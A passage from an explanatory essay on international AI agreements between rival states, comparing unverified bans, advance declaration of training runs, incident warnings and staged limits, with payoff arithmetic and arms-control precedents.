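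Repeated violations of some AI promises would still form a pattern. A laboratory might repeatedly report incidents late, fail to declare medium-sized training runs, or give its AI agents a growing share of the research. Each lapse could be an honest mistake, but twenty in a row would be hard to explain that way. Monitors could use such a record to judge whether a government takes its smaller promises seriously before relying on it to keep a bigger one.

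### What different AI agreements put at risk

A government that can't rely on detection still has several options, and they differ most in how much it stands to lose if its rival cheats.

| Option | What the state gives up | What it risks if its rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Nothing | There is no promise to break, but both sides may race into danger |
| Unverified ban | The forbidden work | Falling behind without knowing it, perhaps permanently |
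| Advance declaration of large training runs | Secrecy about its own runs | A surprise, after it has shown the rival its own plans |
| Incident warnings | Secrecy about its own accidents | A warning that never comes, or a false one |
| Staged limits with a right to leave | A little more of the forbidden work at each stage | The cost of the stages in force before it finds out |

A government can stop without an agreement, as the United States did with its offensive biological weapons program in 1969. It can also continue diplomacy without one. Trachtenberg would keep talking to Russia and China but would not turn the talks into negotiations. Lewis, writing for CEPA, considers AI agreements premature because China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and because nobody understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. Lewis also warns that China might negotiate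 mainly to slow the United States down. In past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

An unverified ban exposes an honest state to the largest loss. In the example where governments fear superintelligence even in their own hands, each should hold back if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will. That threshold assumes a payoff of 0 for holding back while the rival builds. If the rival's system would give it lasting control, the payoff might be −7. Restraint is then worth 3p − 7(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival holds back, and it beats building only if p is above 8/9, or about 89 percent. A bare promise is unlikely to make either government that confident. An unverified ban makes most sense for something that neither side wants, such as an AI system that its own developers expect to lose control of.

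If the parties instead promise to declare large training runs in advance, both can keep developing AI. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful, because it makes surprises less damaging. Such a promise is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last and when the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. Daley would back the promise with monitoring and penalties, such as closer inspections or the loss of market access.

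Advance notice has a precedent in a 1988 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. But early-warning satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch, and nothing comparable exists for a training run. Without monitoring, a government could declare its ordinary runs and hide the important one. The honest side would have revealed its schedule and might feel safer than it was. It would still have a running programme, though, so it could respond sooner than a country that had shut its programme down. A false declaration is also a specific lie that a whistleblower or an old log can later expose, as happened with Syria's list of chemical weapons.

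Agreements to warn of incidents demand the least from each side. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the planned US-China incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. The channel has no verification or enforcement. If one side stays silent about an accident, the other is not much worse off than without the channel, unless it had stopped monitoring for accidents itself. A side that reports a failure risks embarrassment and may reveal a weakness in its own systems.

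Staged limits are meant to bring the benefits of a ban without requiring a country to trust its rival all at once. The strategist Thomas Schelling illustrated the idea in 1960 with two people who each agree to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Either might cheat if the other paid first. If they pay in small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum.

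Introducing a ban in stages depends on each side finding out whether the other has complied. Suppose that an honest state would lose 100 if its rival ignored a full ban, and that the parties introduce the ban in five stages, each of which adds 20 to that loss. Monitors have a 30 percent chance of discovering the cheating during each stage, and the honest state leaves as soon as they do. If the rival cheats from the beginning, the expected loss is 20 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴), or about 55, but it is 100 if the monitors can't detect anything. A patient rival might also comply through the early stages and cheat only when the full ban was in force.

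A right to leave would also let a government that changes its mind about AI withdraw openly instead of cheating, which would give its rivals a public date from which to prepare. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. But a government could still do the forbidden work first and give notice afterwards.

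The right to withdraw is also of little use to a country that can no longer restart in time. After renouncing biological weapons in 1969, the United States kept a defensive biological research programme, which preserved some of its expertise. A country that paused its AI programme could keep its research teams together and its chips in working order, but its rival might take this for preparation to cheat.
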